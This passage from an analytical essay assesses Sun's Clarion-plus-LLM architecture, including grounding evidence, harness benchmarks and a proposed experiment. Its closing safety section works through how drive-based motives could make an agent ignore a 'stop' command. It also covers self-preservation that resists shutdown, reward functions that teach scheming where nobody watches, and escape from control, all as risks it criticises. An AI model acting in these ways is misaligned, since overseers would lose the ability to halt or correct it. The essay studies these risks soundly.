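Both results are weaker than they look. In the study of scenes, the model worked from people's written descriptions, so people had already interpreted the scenes for it. In the study of colours, it received numeric codes for the amounts of red, green and blue in each colour. Similar colours usually have similar codes, so a model could do fairly well by comparing the numbers.

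Text clearly carries some of the structure of space. Researchers predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' internal representations with better-than-chance accuracy, and the predictions were more accurate with larger models. Patel and Pavlick built small grids out of text characters, showed GPT-3 what "left" and "right" meant in a few of them, and found that it could apply the words to new grids, including rotated ones.

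Text carries less information about the senses and the body. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) discusses a study in which Xu and colleagues asked four models to rate about 4,000 words. The models matched people best on scales that had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. They did less well on how strongly people experience it through sight, touch or smell, and worst on experience through moving the hands or feet. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images too, did better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM on scales related to vision. An improvement in vision specifically is what one would expect if images helped, but GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer, so images may not explain the whole gain.

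An earlier paper, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), suggested that a system may need only partial access to the senses to form human-like concepts. Training on human ratings can also help. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that fine-tuning models on some of people's sensory and motor ratings substantially improved their answers. This taught the models more about what people report without giving them a new sense.

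Abstract words are also difficult. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) repeated two experiments in which people had listed the properties or situations a word brought to mind. For "art", a person might list a colourful painting, a feeling of awe and a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and purely verbal associations. They then checked whether 21 models matched people on the same words, for example by giving many emotional answers where people had.

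In the first experiment, which used 293 abstract nouns, the best model's answers had a correlation of about 0.38 with people's, while the answers of two groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. The human answers came from a German study and the models saw English translations, which may have widened the gap. But the second experiment, which used other words and categories, found a similar gap, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.92. The models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models did not do reliably better, and neither training on images nor rewording the prompt closed the gap.

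The same models did much better when the researchers asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, taste and smell. The best came within about 0.1 of the human correlation, and larger models did better. In two smaller models, Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features related to the senses and to social life. Strengthening these features made the models list more sensory and social properties, so the models had the knowledge but did not use it as people do.

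This is awkward for Sun's comparison of LLMs to intuition, because the models resembled people less on the unprompted task, and what comes to mind unprompted is closer to intuition than a considered rating on a scale. He accepts that LLMs match human meaning only partly, citing a study in which they captured about 80% of people's understanding of how parts relate to wholes. He thinks this is probably because they lack explicit thinking. However, the largest gap in Xu and colleagues' results concerns movement, which is mostly implicit in Sun's theory, so a symbolic level would not fill it.

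### What Clarion would add

Sun briefly discusses grounding in his January 2024 paper. In the original Clarion, perceptual and motor modules connect to the neural bottom level, and the symbols at the top are grounded through their links to that level. In the new version, the same modules may connect to LLMs, or LLMs that handle images and sound may replace those modules.

Sun also says that text-only LLMs already have referential grounding, and that sensors and limbs help by providing more information but are not necessary. If so, the architecture adds little grounding, since the LLM already has it and a multimodal LLM can also take in images and sound. The architecture does link symbols to the neural level, but that link matters more to Clarion than to the LLM, because without it Clarion's top level would be in the position of Harnad's dictionary learner.

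The new design seems to weaken even that link. The old concept nodes were wired directly to features in the neural level, but the levels now exchange ordinary sentences. The word "knife" in a rule therefore reaches the LLM only as part of a prompt, just as a user's instruction does. This may work well, but Clarion's symbols are then only as well grounded as those of any agent that keeps a file of written rules.

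Clarion's grounding was also unproven before the change to LLMs. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* describes Clarion as a serious attempt at Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because it learns rules from what its networks have already mastered. But the review also says the approach has yet to show robustness and flexibility in using what it learns. That criticism concerns early versions with small networks. Replacing those networks with LLMs should make the system much more flexible, but the improvement would come mainly from the LLMs. Sun's papers on the new version do not test its grounding.

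A fair test would put Clarion and an ordinary agent in the same unfamiliar house, with the same multimodal model, camera and arm, and ask each to fetch a knife. If Clarion's links between levels help, it should do better than the ordinary agent on the second and third visits, once it has rules about where things are kept.

### The case against starting from text

Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thinking Beyond Tokens* that general intelligence must come from combining perception, a body and grounded reasoning, and that larger language models will not produce it. Their example is a child who learns to catch a ball by moving around. They still build on language models, adding memory, planning and other modules. Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Alison Gopnik raise deeper objections, which also apply to Clarion when LLMs fill its bottom level.

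Sutton objected in his interview with Patel that an LLM learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. An animal expects a result when it acts, and learns when the result surprises it. In his view, an LLM in use makes no such prediction about the world and does not learn from being wrong. The original Clarion, whose networks learned by trial and error, is closer to this kind of animal learning than the version with pretrained LLMs.

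LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that AI needs a world model, a learned ability to predict how a physical situation will change. He has compared the data available to a child and to an LLM. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

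through the eyes alone. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM, which nobody could read in a thousand lifetimes. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, so the child has not received as many separate facts, but LeCun regards the repetition as useful because predictable patterns are what a network can learn from. He wants the network to predict an abstract summary of what comes next, not every word or pixel.

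Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, stresses that children find things out by trying them. Her experiments with Eunice Yiu and others indicate that both children and adults consider how controllable and how varied an effect is when they decide what to try. Large AI models pass on what people have found out, and Gopnik and three co-authors wrote in *Science* in 2025 that these models are cultural and social technologies, like writing or libraries. Gopnik's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) includes the tale of stone soup, in which travellers offer to make soup from a stone and persuade the villagers to add all the real ingredients. She has used the tale to argue that the ingredients of AI also come from people.

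Yiu, Gopnik and a colleague tested the difference in 2023 by asking children and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with compasses, and a teapot, which has a round base. Children chose the useful object more often than the models did. Those models are now old, and a reasoning model of 2026 would probably choose the teapot. But choosing from a list is different from exploring, so a higher score would not answer Gopnik's main point.

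### Robots that learn words, sights and movements together

Some robots now run on a single network, called a vision-language-action model, that takes in camera images and a spoken or written request and puts out movements. An early version, Google's RT-1, encoded the robot's actions as tokens, so the network could predict the next movement the way an LLM predicts the next word. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a finished LLM connected to a robot gains no new ability to refer to things if it only translates requests into commands for a separate controller. In Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, by contrast, training shapes some of the internal states because they help the robot to act successfully.

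Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), a single network trained on both web material and robot demonstrations, offers evidence on whether learning from text and images is a bad start. In situations that the robot data did not cover, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, which had learned mainly from demonstrations. It picked up a rock when asked for something that could serve as a hammer. Knowledge from the web therefore transferred to real objects, which is hard to explain if the words in it were not about anything. Choosing the rock is still not discovery in Gopnik's sense, since people have written a great deal about using rocks as hammers.

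Sutton could object that these robots mostly imitate people, as LLMs do. Physical Intelligence addressed this in late 2025 with a version that also learned from its own attempts and from human corrections, which made it more reliable at jobs such as making espresso. That result supports Patel's suggestion to Sutton that a system could start from human knowledge and then learn from experience. It doesn't show that this approach is best, because nobody has trained a robot of similar ability from experience alone.

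LeCun's approach has had some success too. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of data from robots. It could move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had not seen by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the action whose result came closest to a picture of the goal. Learning from video reduced the need for robot data, much as learning from the web did for RT-2, so the two results don't settle whether video or web data is the better starting point. Both results are evidence against the claim that only a living body can connect a system to its surroundings, at least if the connection is judged by what the system can do.

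Neither kind of robot needed a symbolic level to link words with objects. Some designs do have two parts. In Helix, which the company Figure announced in 2025, one network interprets the scene and the request several times a second, and a smaller one adjusts the robot's joints 200 times a second. Figure calls them System 2 and System 1, but both are neural networks. Figure divided the work because a large network is too slow to control a hand, whereas Sun separates his levels by how they represent knowledge.

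## Is it human-likeness that helps, or any good structure?

Figure's engineers would have had the same reason to split Helix into two networks if the human mind worked differently. Sun's case depends on structure copied from human psychology improving an LLM more than other structure would. If an engineer adds a planner to an agent and its score rises, that is evidence only that structure helps.

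### The same model in different harnesses

Researchers can measure the value of structure by running one model in several harnesses. Some published differences are large. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. But most such figures come from a single run of each combination, and the same agent's score can change from one run to the next.

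*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation by running seven models in three coding harnesses and repeating many of the runs unchanged. The simplest harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and adds about 800 tokens of instructions to every step. Claude Code adds 16,600 tokens and OpenCode 7,000. Both also provide special tools for editing files and shorten the conversation when it grows too long.

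On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%. On a set of 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 percentage points, and the data rule out an average difference much above one point in either direction.

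The choice of harness did matter for some models. With one Qwen model, OpenCode's success rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. One model also cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

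*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro. It tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between repeated runs.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two commercial harnesses with METR's own simpler ones on this measure. One of METR's, ReAct, is a plain loop of acting and looking at the result. In another, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. To allow for chance, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples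 of the data. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in about half of these samples (50.7%). With GPT-5, Codex had a longer time horizon than Triframe in only 14.5%.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found larger effects on general questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three harnesses. One was a ReAct loop, one wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between the best and worst harness if runs spoiled by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points if they are counted as failures.

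The experiment probably overstates the benefit of planning, for two reasons. Starace turned off the models' own reasoning, so a harness that made them plan partly restored something they would normally do themselves. The ReAct loop also had different web tools.

How much the harness matters also varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether models rank in the same order under different harnesses. Agreement scores ranged from 0.15 on a web-use test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the low figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. A harness can also change how an agent fails. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) gave two models 50 command-line tasks and found that each harness had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. In OpenCode, for example, agents tended to idle until time ran out.

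### Games that punish forgetting

Harnesses have made a far bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score for a level depends on the square of the player's efficiency compared with a human baseline, so a model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets a quarter of the credit.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, describes harnesses that researchers built while looking at three of the games and then ran on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that a team at Duke University had built. The same harness made no difference in another game, where the model scored 0.0% with and without it.

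Much of the later difference came from what the harness let the model remember. The benchmark's Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest messages once the history exceeds 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found a similar effect with a later model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which makes the same two changes.

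Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to find out which change mattered, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games.

| Harness | Old messages | Prompt invites notes | Keeps earlier reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Standard with summaries | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summaries without notes | Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
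| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries and a one-sentence invitation to take notes recovered most of the difference without keeping any private reasoning. These figures are rough, because Lencevicius chose games with a large gap and counted one run for each combination. Two runs of the Standard harness on one game scored 58 and 18.

A separate experiment by Lencevicius has much firmer results. The model learned a fact early in an episode and needed it later, after the harness had dropped the message containing it. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and succeeded in all 200 episodes, compared with 15 of 200 when it could not, which is about what guessing would achieve. A model from a second company succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up and in none when it could not.

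This probably explains much of the contrast between coding and the games. A coding agent can reopen a file it has forgotten, but an agent that forgets what it worked out about a game has to use more actions to work it out again. The harness matters most when it discards information that the model cannot recover.

None of this requires a theory of the human mind. A harness that saves a model's reasoning word for word keeps more than people usually remember of their own thoughts. The model can also supply some of the structure itself. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. For example, it wrote "9−=(39,4)" to record which point on the screen operated one of the controls. When ARC Prize let the model run code in another harness, it wrote a maze solver and planners.

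Hand-built structure can even hurt performance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes The Duck, a winning entry whose developers kept the harness light and let the model choose how to work. They found that hand-crafted tools made results worse, and credited their gains to better base models and the use of images.

### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

On coding tasks, the choice of harness seems to matter less for stronger models. In Dan and colleagues' comparison, the weakest model's score varied by 7.5 points between harnesses, and the two stronger models' scores varied by less than 2. The stronger models solved about 96% of the tasks, which left little room for a harness to help. But the pattern held on the 51 hardest tasks. The weakest model solved between 21 and 32 of them depending on the harness, one of the stronger models between 41 and 45, and the other 43 or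 44. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every harness.

Starace had predicted the same for general questions and registered the prediction before running the experiment, but the results contradicted it. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from added structure, while GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the three harnesses. Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of three equally good harnesses, so those 6 points are weak evidence of any effect. The models' reasoning was off, so the experiment also provides little evidence of how reasoning models would do.

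In the games, the gap was larger for the newer OpenAI model, at 37 points for GPT-6 Astra and 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two figures come from different sets of games. GPT-6 Astra's gap fell from about 80 points at the lowest level of reasoning to 36 at the highest, though it was only about 61 with no reasoning at all. More reasoning before each move can apparently make up for some of what the harness discarded, but the loss was still large at the highest level.

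So harnesses don't necessarily stop mattering as models improve. Better models need less help with tasks they can do themselves, such as planning or finding the right file, which fits the weak reading of the bitter lesson. But they still cannot use information that the harness has deleted. Useful harness features also tend to move into the models and the services that supply them. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step prompting, which began outside the model and was later built by OpenAI into o1, its first reasoning model.

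### What agents share with the older architectures

If engineers who built successful agents had copied their designs from cognitive architectures, that would be some evidence that psychology is a useful guide. Fan and Lan's July 2026 review compares ten older architectures, including Soar, ACT-R and Clarion, with eight general frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and with the 42 specialised systems. They grade each match between an old mechanism and a modern one on two scales.

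| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E1 | The modern system's developers name the older architecture as a source of the mechanism |
| E2 | Nobody documents a link, but the stored information and the way it controls the system correspond |
| E3 | The modern mechanism solves the same problem in a different way |
| E4 | Only the general layout is similar |
| D0 | The two share an idea or a label |
| D1 | The agent has a similar operation that it can call |
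| D2 | The agent stores the relevant information in an explicit form |
| D3 | A definite event triggers the mechanism automatically |
| D4 | Experience changes how the mechanism behaves in future |

The E grades describe the evidence that an agent's design descends from a cognitive architecture, and the D grades describe how fully the agent has adopted a given mechanism. For example, an agent that can call a memory search is at D1 for that mechanism, and one that learns from its results which memories to keep is at D4. The two scales are independent, so a system may implement much or little of Soar whether or not it cites it.

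Fan and Lan's detailed list contains 19 matches. Only one has documented descent. It is a group of systems that combine LLMs with BDI (belief, desire and intention), an older design in which an agent explicitly records its beliefs, goals and commitments. Of the other 18, four are graded E2, thirteen E3 and one E4. Nine of the 19 reach D4, so modern agents have adopted many of these mechanisms in a deep form, mostly without documented descent.

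The match for Clarion is a system called SCALAR. It uses written descriptions of a skill's conditions and effects to guide the training of the skill, then corrects the descriptions from the results of practice. This resembles Clarion's two-way learning between levels. Fan and Lan grade it E2 and D4. They think it still lacks a reliable way to judge when to use a skill and when to fall back on something else.

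Sun could reasonably count this convergence in psychology's favour. If engineers who ignored psychology kept arriving at the same mechanisms, psychologists may have identified things that any capable agent needs. But the engineers did so without following the psychology, which undermines the claim that they must start from the human mind. The grades also can't prove independence, since an engineer may have learned an idea from a textbook without citing it. And not all ten architectures are theories of the human mind. Hearsay-II, for example, came from 1970s speech-recognition research.

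### Five missing combinations

Fan and Lan think the older architectures are now most useful as examples of how to combine mechanisms. They identify five combinations that no system in their sample fully implements.

| Source | What the older designs combine | What current agents have |
|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | How accessible a memory is, how long recall takes and how useful the resulting action is | Learned rules for what to store, with no link between all three |
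| Soar | A specific kind of impasse, an isolated workspace and a new rule made from the solution | Diagnosis, recovery and learning from failure, in separate systems |
| LIDA, a model of attention | Competition for a small workspace, sharing of the winning content with every other part, and learning what to admit next time | A small shared workspace that doesn't learn from results what to admit |
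| BDI and MIDCA, which monitors its own reasoning | A lasting commitment to a goal, conditions for reconsidering it, and power to change method midway | Explicit goals in particular fields, and changes of method between runs |
| EPIC and Sigma, which model timing and uncertainty | An estimate of uncertainty that lasts through the whole task and decides where to spend effort and when to stop | Uncertainty or a budget that controls single decisions |

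The ACT-R combination shows why joining mechanisms might matter. An agent could skip a slow search for a fact when the action depending on it has little value, and search longer when a mistake would be serious. An agent that learns only what to store cannot adjust its searches in this way.

Fan and Lan began with six missing combinations, then found that one already existed in a system called GraSP. GraSP chooses among stored skills, checks each step, attempts limited repairs and makes a new plan if they fail. Their sample closed on 26 July 2026, so other systems may have implemented more of the missing combinations since.

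The grades are provisional because one person did the coding and no second coder has independently checked it. Each grade also records the deepest example that Fan and Lan found, so it doesn't show how common a mechanism is.

They don't claim that any of the five combinations would improve an agent, and they name results that would count against each one. The Soar combination would fail, for instance, if agents misdiagnosed their impasses or kept repeating the same failures. They want researchers to test each combination with the same model, tools and budget, and to drop it if a simpler mechanism does as well.

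### Removing only the human-like part

To show that human-likeness helps, an experimenter would have to remove or scramble the human-like part of a system while leaving its computing budget unchanged. Liu and Han, METR and Starace compared whole harnesses, so their results cannot isolate the effect of such a part. Sun's papers on the new Clarion contain no such experiment, and Fan and Lan propose some but did not run them. The nearest evidence concerns memory, where making stored information fade as it does in human memory did little to improve accuracy.

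*Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) describes a system that would suit the experiment. Most agents reflect only after a failure or at the end of a task. Su's agent has a regular "heartbeat" signal that prompts a scheduler to choose a mental activity such as planning, criticising, recalling or dreaming. The scheduler learns from past records when to use each one, much as people develop habits of thought.

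Su reports that the scheduler learns this successfully and can take on new activities. But an agent with a heartbeat may do better just because it thinks more. An experimenter could give a second agent the same number of extra LLM calls and choose its activities at random. If the second agent did as well, the extra thinking would explain the improvement. If the agent with the learned schedule did better, a third agent with a learned schedule but activities unlike human ones would show whether the resemblance to people mattered.

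*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) applies this sort of control to agents that revise their own harness as they go. Such an agent might improve because its harness gets better, or only because it gets more attempts, so the paper compares it with an agent that keeps refining its attempts with a fixed harness. On ARC-AGI-3, revising the harness still brought clear benefits, so this kind of control is practical and doesn't make every effect disappear.

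### An experiment that could decide the matter

The simplest experiment would use one model and one token budget in four set-ups:

- a plain loop such as ReAct;
- an engineered harness with notes, summaries and checks, built by people free to ignore psychology;
- a psychological architecture, such as the new Clarion;
- a neutral copy of that architecture, with the same number of LLM calls and as much storage, but with the human-like parts replaced by ordinary ones.

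The neutral copy could replace Clarion's drives with a fixed goal and its activation-based memory with a simple search by date. Random replacements would be a poor choice, because an agent that sends its questions to the wrong place will fail whether or not the original design was human-like.

Each set-up should get the same total number of tokens, since an architecture with many parts makes more LLM calls per task. The budget should also be large enough that no set-up fails just because it runs out of tokens. METR checked this by raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million, which barely changed the result.

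The builders of the engineered harness and of the architecture would need equal time to tune them on practice tasks, and the experimenters should then test both on tasks that neither team has seen. The tasks must leave room for improvement, which rules out most of SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the best systems solve about 99%. In some tasks, the agent should be unable to look up a fact it has lost, because harnesses have differed most on tasks of this kind. The agents should have no internet access. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real solution from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

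The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that the engineered harness succeeds on 60% of tasks and the psychological architecture on 66%. The number of tasks each needs, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The first number comes from the 5% level and the second from the 80% chance of detection. With 0.66 and 0.60 this gives 7.84 × (0.2244 + 0.24) / 0.0036, or about 1,010 tasks for each set-up. With 200 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.4644 / 200), or about 4.8 points. A true gap of 6 points is then only about 1.25 standard errors, and the experiment would detect it roughly one time in four.

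This calculation assumes that the two set-ups attempt different tasks. If they attempt the same ones, only the tasks on which their outcomes differ affect the comparison. In Liu and Han's tests, changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of the hardest tasks. At that rate, only the architecture would succeed on 9.5% of tasks and only the engineered harness on 3.5%, and about 280 shared tasks would be enough. A psychological architecture may work differently enough to alter more outcomes. At 26%, the rate Liu and Han found for a change of model, the experiment would need about 560 shared tasks.

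The number of tasks needed to detect an advantage grows with the inverse square of its size. A 2-point advantage would take about nine times as many tasks as a 6-point one. Differences as small as 2 points are common between coding harnesses, so the worse system could easily score higher in a trial on a few dozen tasks.

If the architecture beat both the engineered harness and its own neutral copy, that would show that its human-like parts helped. If it beat the plain loop but tied with the copy, that would show that good structure helped, whatever its origin. If it lost to the engineered harness, Sun could still say that this version of Clarion was badly built, so one failure would be weaker evidence against the general idea than failures by several different architectures. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model would show whether any advantage lasts.

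## Would human-like motives and readable rules make systems safer?

Counting completed tasks would test only part of Sun's case. Sun also claims that human-like motives would bring LLMs closer to human values and help people and machines understand each other, and that explicit rules would make systems more reliable. Either claim could be right without the other, since an engineer could build an agent with readable rules and no human-like motives, or one with such motives and no readable rules.

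Sun's argument about motives starts from trust between people. People can often predict what a colleague will do because they know what the colleague wants, and Sun expects machines with similar wants to be predictable in the same way. To link motives with values, he cites *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018), which compares two computational models of how people judge right and wrong. That research is on people, and a system could predict human moral judgements accurately and still act on other considerations.

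### From drives to goals and rewards

Clarion's social drives include affiliation, deference, fairness, honour and nurturance, but also power, autonomy and achievement. Its physical drives include hunger, thirst and the avoidance of danger. Gomez and Sun (2024), in *A "Rational" Framework for Self-Control*, calculate the strength of a drive as

drive strength = stimulus × deficit

The stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to the drive, and the deficit is the agent's inclination towards that drive. A party is a strong stimulus for affiliation, but a loner with a small deficit will feel little urge to socialise. In *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, Wilson, Helie and Sun multiply the stimulus by the deficit and by a gain, which sets how much the drive matters overall, then add a baseline so that the drive never quite disappears.

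Each drive then supports the goals that would satisfy it. The strength of a goal is the sum, over all drives, of

relevance of the drive to the goal × drive strength

and Clarion chooses among goals at random, with odds that favour the stronger ones. The probability of choosing a goal of strength s is proportional to e^(s/τ), where τ, the "temperature", controls how random the choice is.

Suppose someone asks a Clarion agent for a knife. In one of Gomez and Sun's simulations, the achievement drive has a stimulus of 0.7 and a deficit of 1, which gives it a strength of 0.7. If the relevance of achievement to fetching the knife is 1, that goal also has a strength of 0.7. The agent sets off, and the person calls out, "Stop, leave it," which stimulates the deference drive. If that drive has an illustrative stimulus of 0.9 and deficit of 0.6, stopping has a strength of 0.54. With a temperature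 of 0.8, which Gomez and Sun used for a different choice, the agent carries on fetching the knife about 55% of the time.

Learning could make this worse. Gomez and Sun value a goal by multiplying the strength of each drive by how well the goal would satisfy it, then adding the products. The total can also serve as the reward. If delivering the knife satisfies achievement at 0.9, the reward is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If stopping satisfies deference equally well, the reward is 0.54 × 0.9, or about 0.49. Reinforcement learning would therefore favour delivering the knife.

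Raising the deference deficit to 1 would make stopping the stronger goal, but at the same temperature the agent would still stop only 56% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise this to 88%. Wilson and colleagues' preferred method also gives the current goal a bonus to keep the agent from switching goals too often, although the bonus would make the agent harder to interrupt. A program that halts the agent whenever someone says "stop" would work better than any of these settings, but the safety would then come from the program, not the motives.

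### Which human motives to copy

The danger of copying human motives is clearest for self-preservation. With every input set to 1, Wilson and colleagues' sample gains and baselines give avoiding physical danger a score of 0.98, compared with 0.70 for affiliation and 0.50 for achievement. This ranking is sensible in a model of people, since most people would break off a conversation to leave a burning building. In an AI system that treats being switched off as a danger, the same priorities would favour resisting the people in charge of it.

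Leaving out a drive for self-preservation would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem completely. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it can't reach the goal if someone turns it off. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent with authentic intrinsic motivation might enjoy tasks that are useless or far from what people asked for, and so escape their control.

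Human self-control also fails, and a realistic model has to fail in the same way. Gomez and Sun simulated an experiment in which 85 people chose from fruit and chocolate while remembering either one digit or eight. Among people remembering one digit, stated preferences predicted how much chocolate they took (a correlation of 0.60). Among those remembering eight, automatic associations predicted it better than stated preferences did (0.45 compared with 0.24). Clarion reproduced the pattern closely, though Gomez and Sun had assigned less explicit processing to the simulated people with eight digits.

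In Clarion, a change in motives can also weaken explicit control. Gomez and Sun calculate the benefit of explicit thinking as the value of the goal minus a cost of 0.16, which gives 0.63 − 0.16 = 0.47 for the achievement figures above. If long effort satisfied the drive and halved its deficit, the benefit would fall to 0.155, and the agent would rely more on its implicit level. That may describe a tired person well, but a safety rule should not lose influence during a long shift, so psychological realism and reliability conflict here.

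People with all of Clarion's social drives still cheat, bully and start wars. Sun could reply that most people behave decently most of the time, and that affiliation and fairness are part of the reason. But other people of roughly equal strength also restrain them. Thousands of copies of one AI system, all with the same drive for power, might face no such restraint.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes a more careful case for copying some human motives. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into a large part that learns during a person's life and a much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies innate drives. He thinks people's concern for one another depends on some of those drives. A few intelligent people grow up in ordinary families yet feel little guilt or compassion, which suggests that upbringing alone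 doesn't produce this concern. If researchers worked out how the social drives operate, they could build them into an AI system that learns as the brain does, and perhaps leave out jealousy and the desire for status.

This plan is attractive because humans already show that such drives can work. However, Byrnes admits that nobody yet knows in enough detail how they work.

In *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025), Byrnes also argues that if a reward depends only on an agent's behaviour and visible results, a capable agent will learn to misbehave where nobody will notice. Punishing theft teaches "don't steal" and "don't get caught" equally well. Human guilt, by contrast, can respond to the mere thought of stealing. Sun's 2025 design calculates drive satisfaction from states of the outside world or a simulated one, so Byrnes's criticism seems to apply to it, even though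 the drives have human names.

A designer could easily remove an undesirable drive from Clarion, for example by setting the gain of the power drive to zero. But Sun's argument for copying the mind relies on evidence about how the whole set of motives works in people, and that evidence applies less to an edited set. The balance between drives can matter a great deal. In simulations by Sun's team, agents foraged with drives for food, reproduction and honour, and weakening the honour drive helped them survive where food was plentiful. The evidence for the whole set is also limited. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) notes that Clarion's coverage of motivation is rudimentary by its own account.

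*From Language to Drives* (2026) starts instead from what people want a robot to do, and proposes an architecture in which language and vision models help turn those purposes into the robot's drives. A gardening robot might have a drive to keep the plants watered, but none for status. This keeps Clarion's idea that drives should organise behaviour and learning, but drops the idea that they should be human drives. Someone still has to state the purpose correctly, since a robot with a strong drive to water plants might flood the greenhouse.

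### Agents without motives, and values from training

Sun counts lack of autonomy among the faults of LLMs, but Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants some AI systems to be designed without it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but pursues no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate its own uncertainty. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain. If an article claimed that a medicine was safe, for example, the system would record that someone had written this and try to explain why.

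Such a system could also act as a guard on ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high. The guard would have no stake in the outcome. But companies want systems that act, and a question-answering system becomes an agent as soon as someone connects it to a loop that prompts it for the next action and carries out the answer. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on people choosing not to do this, or on the guard working well enough when they do.

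LLM developers mostly try to instil values and acceptance of oversight through training. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to prioritise not undermining legitimate human oversight over its other values, because training may have left it with mistaken values that nobody has noticed. Claude may object openly but should not resist correction through deceit or sabotage. In Clarion, competing drives would decide a case like the interrupted knife errand, whereas the constitution specifies in advance which value should take priority.

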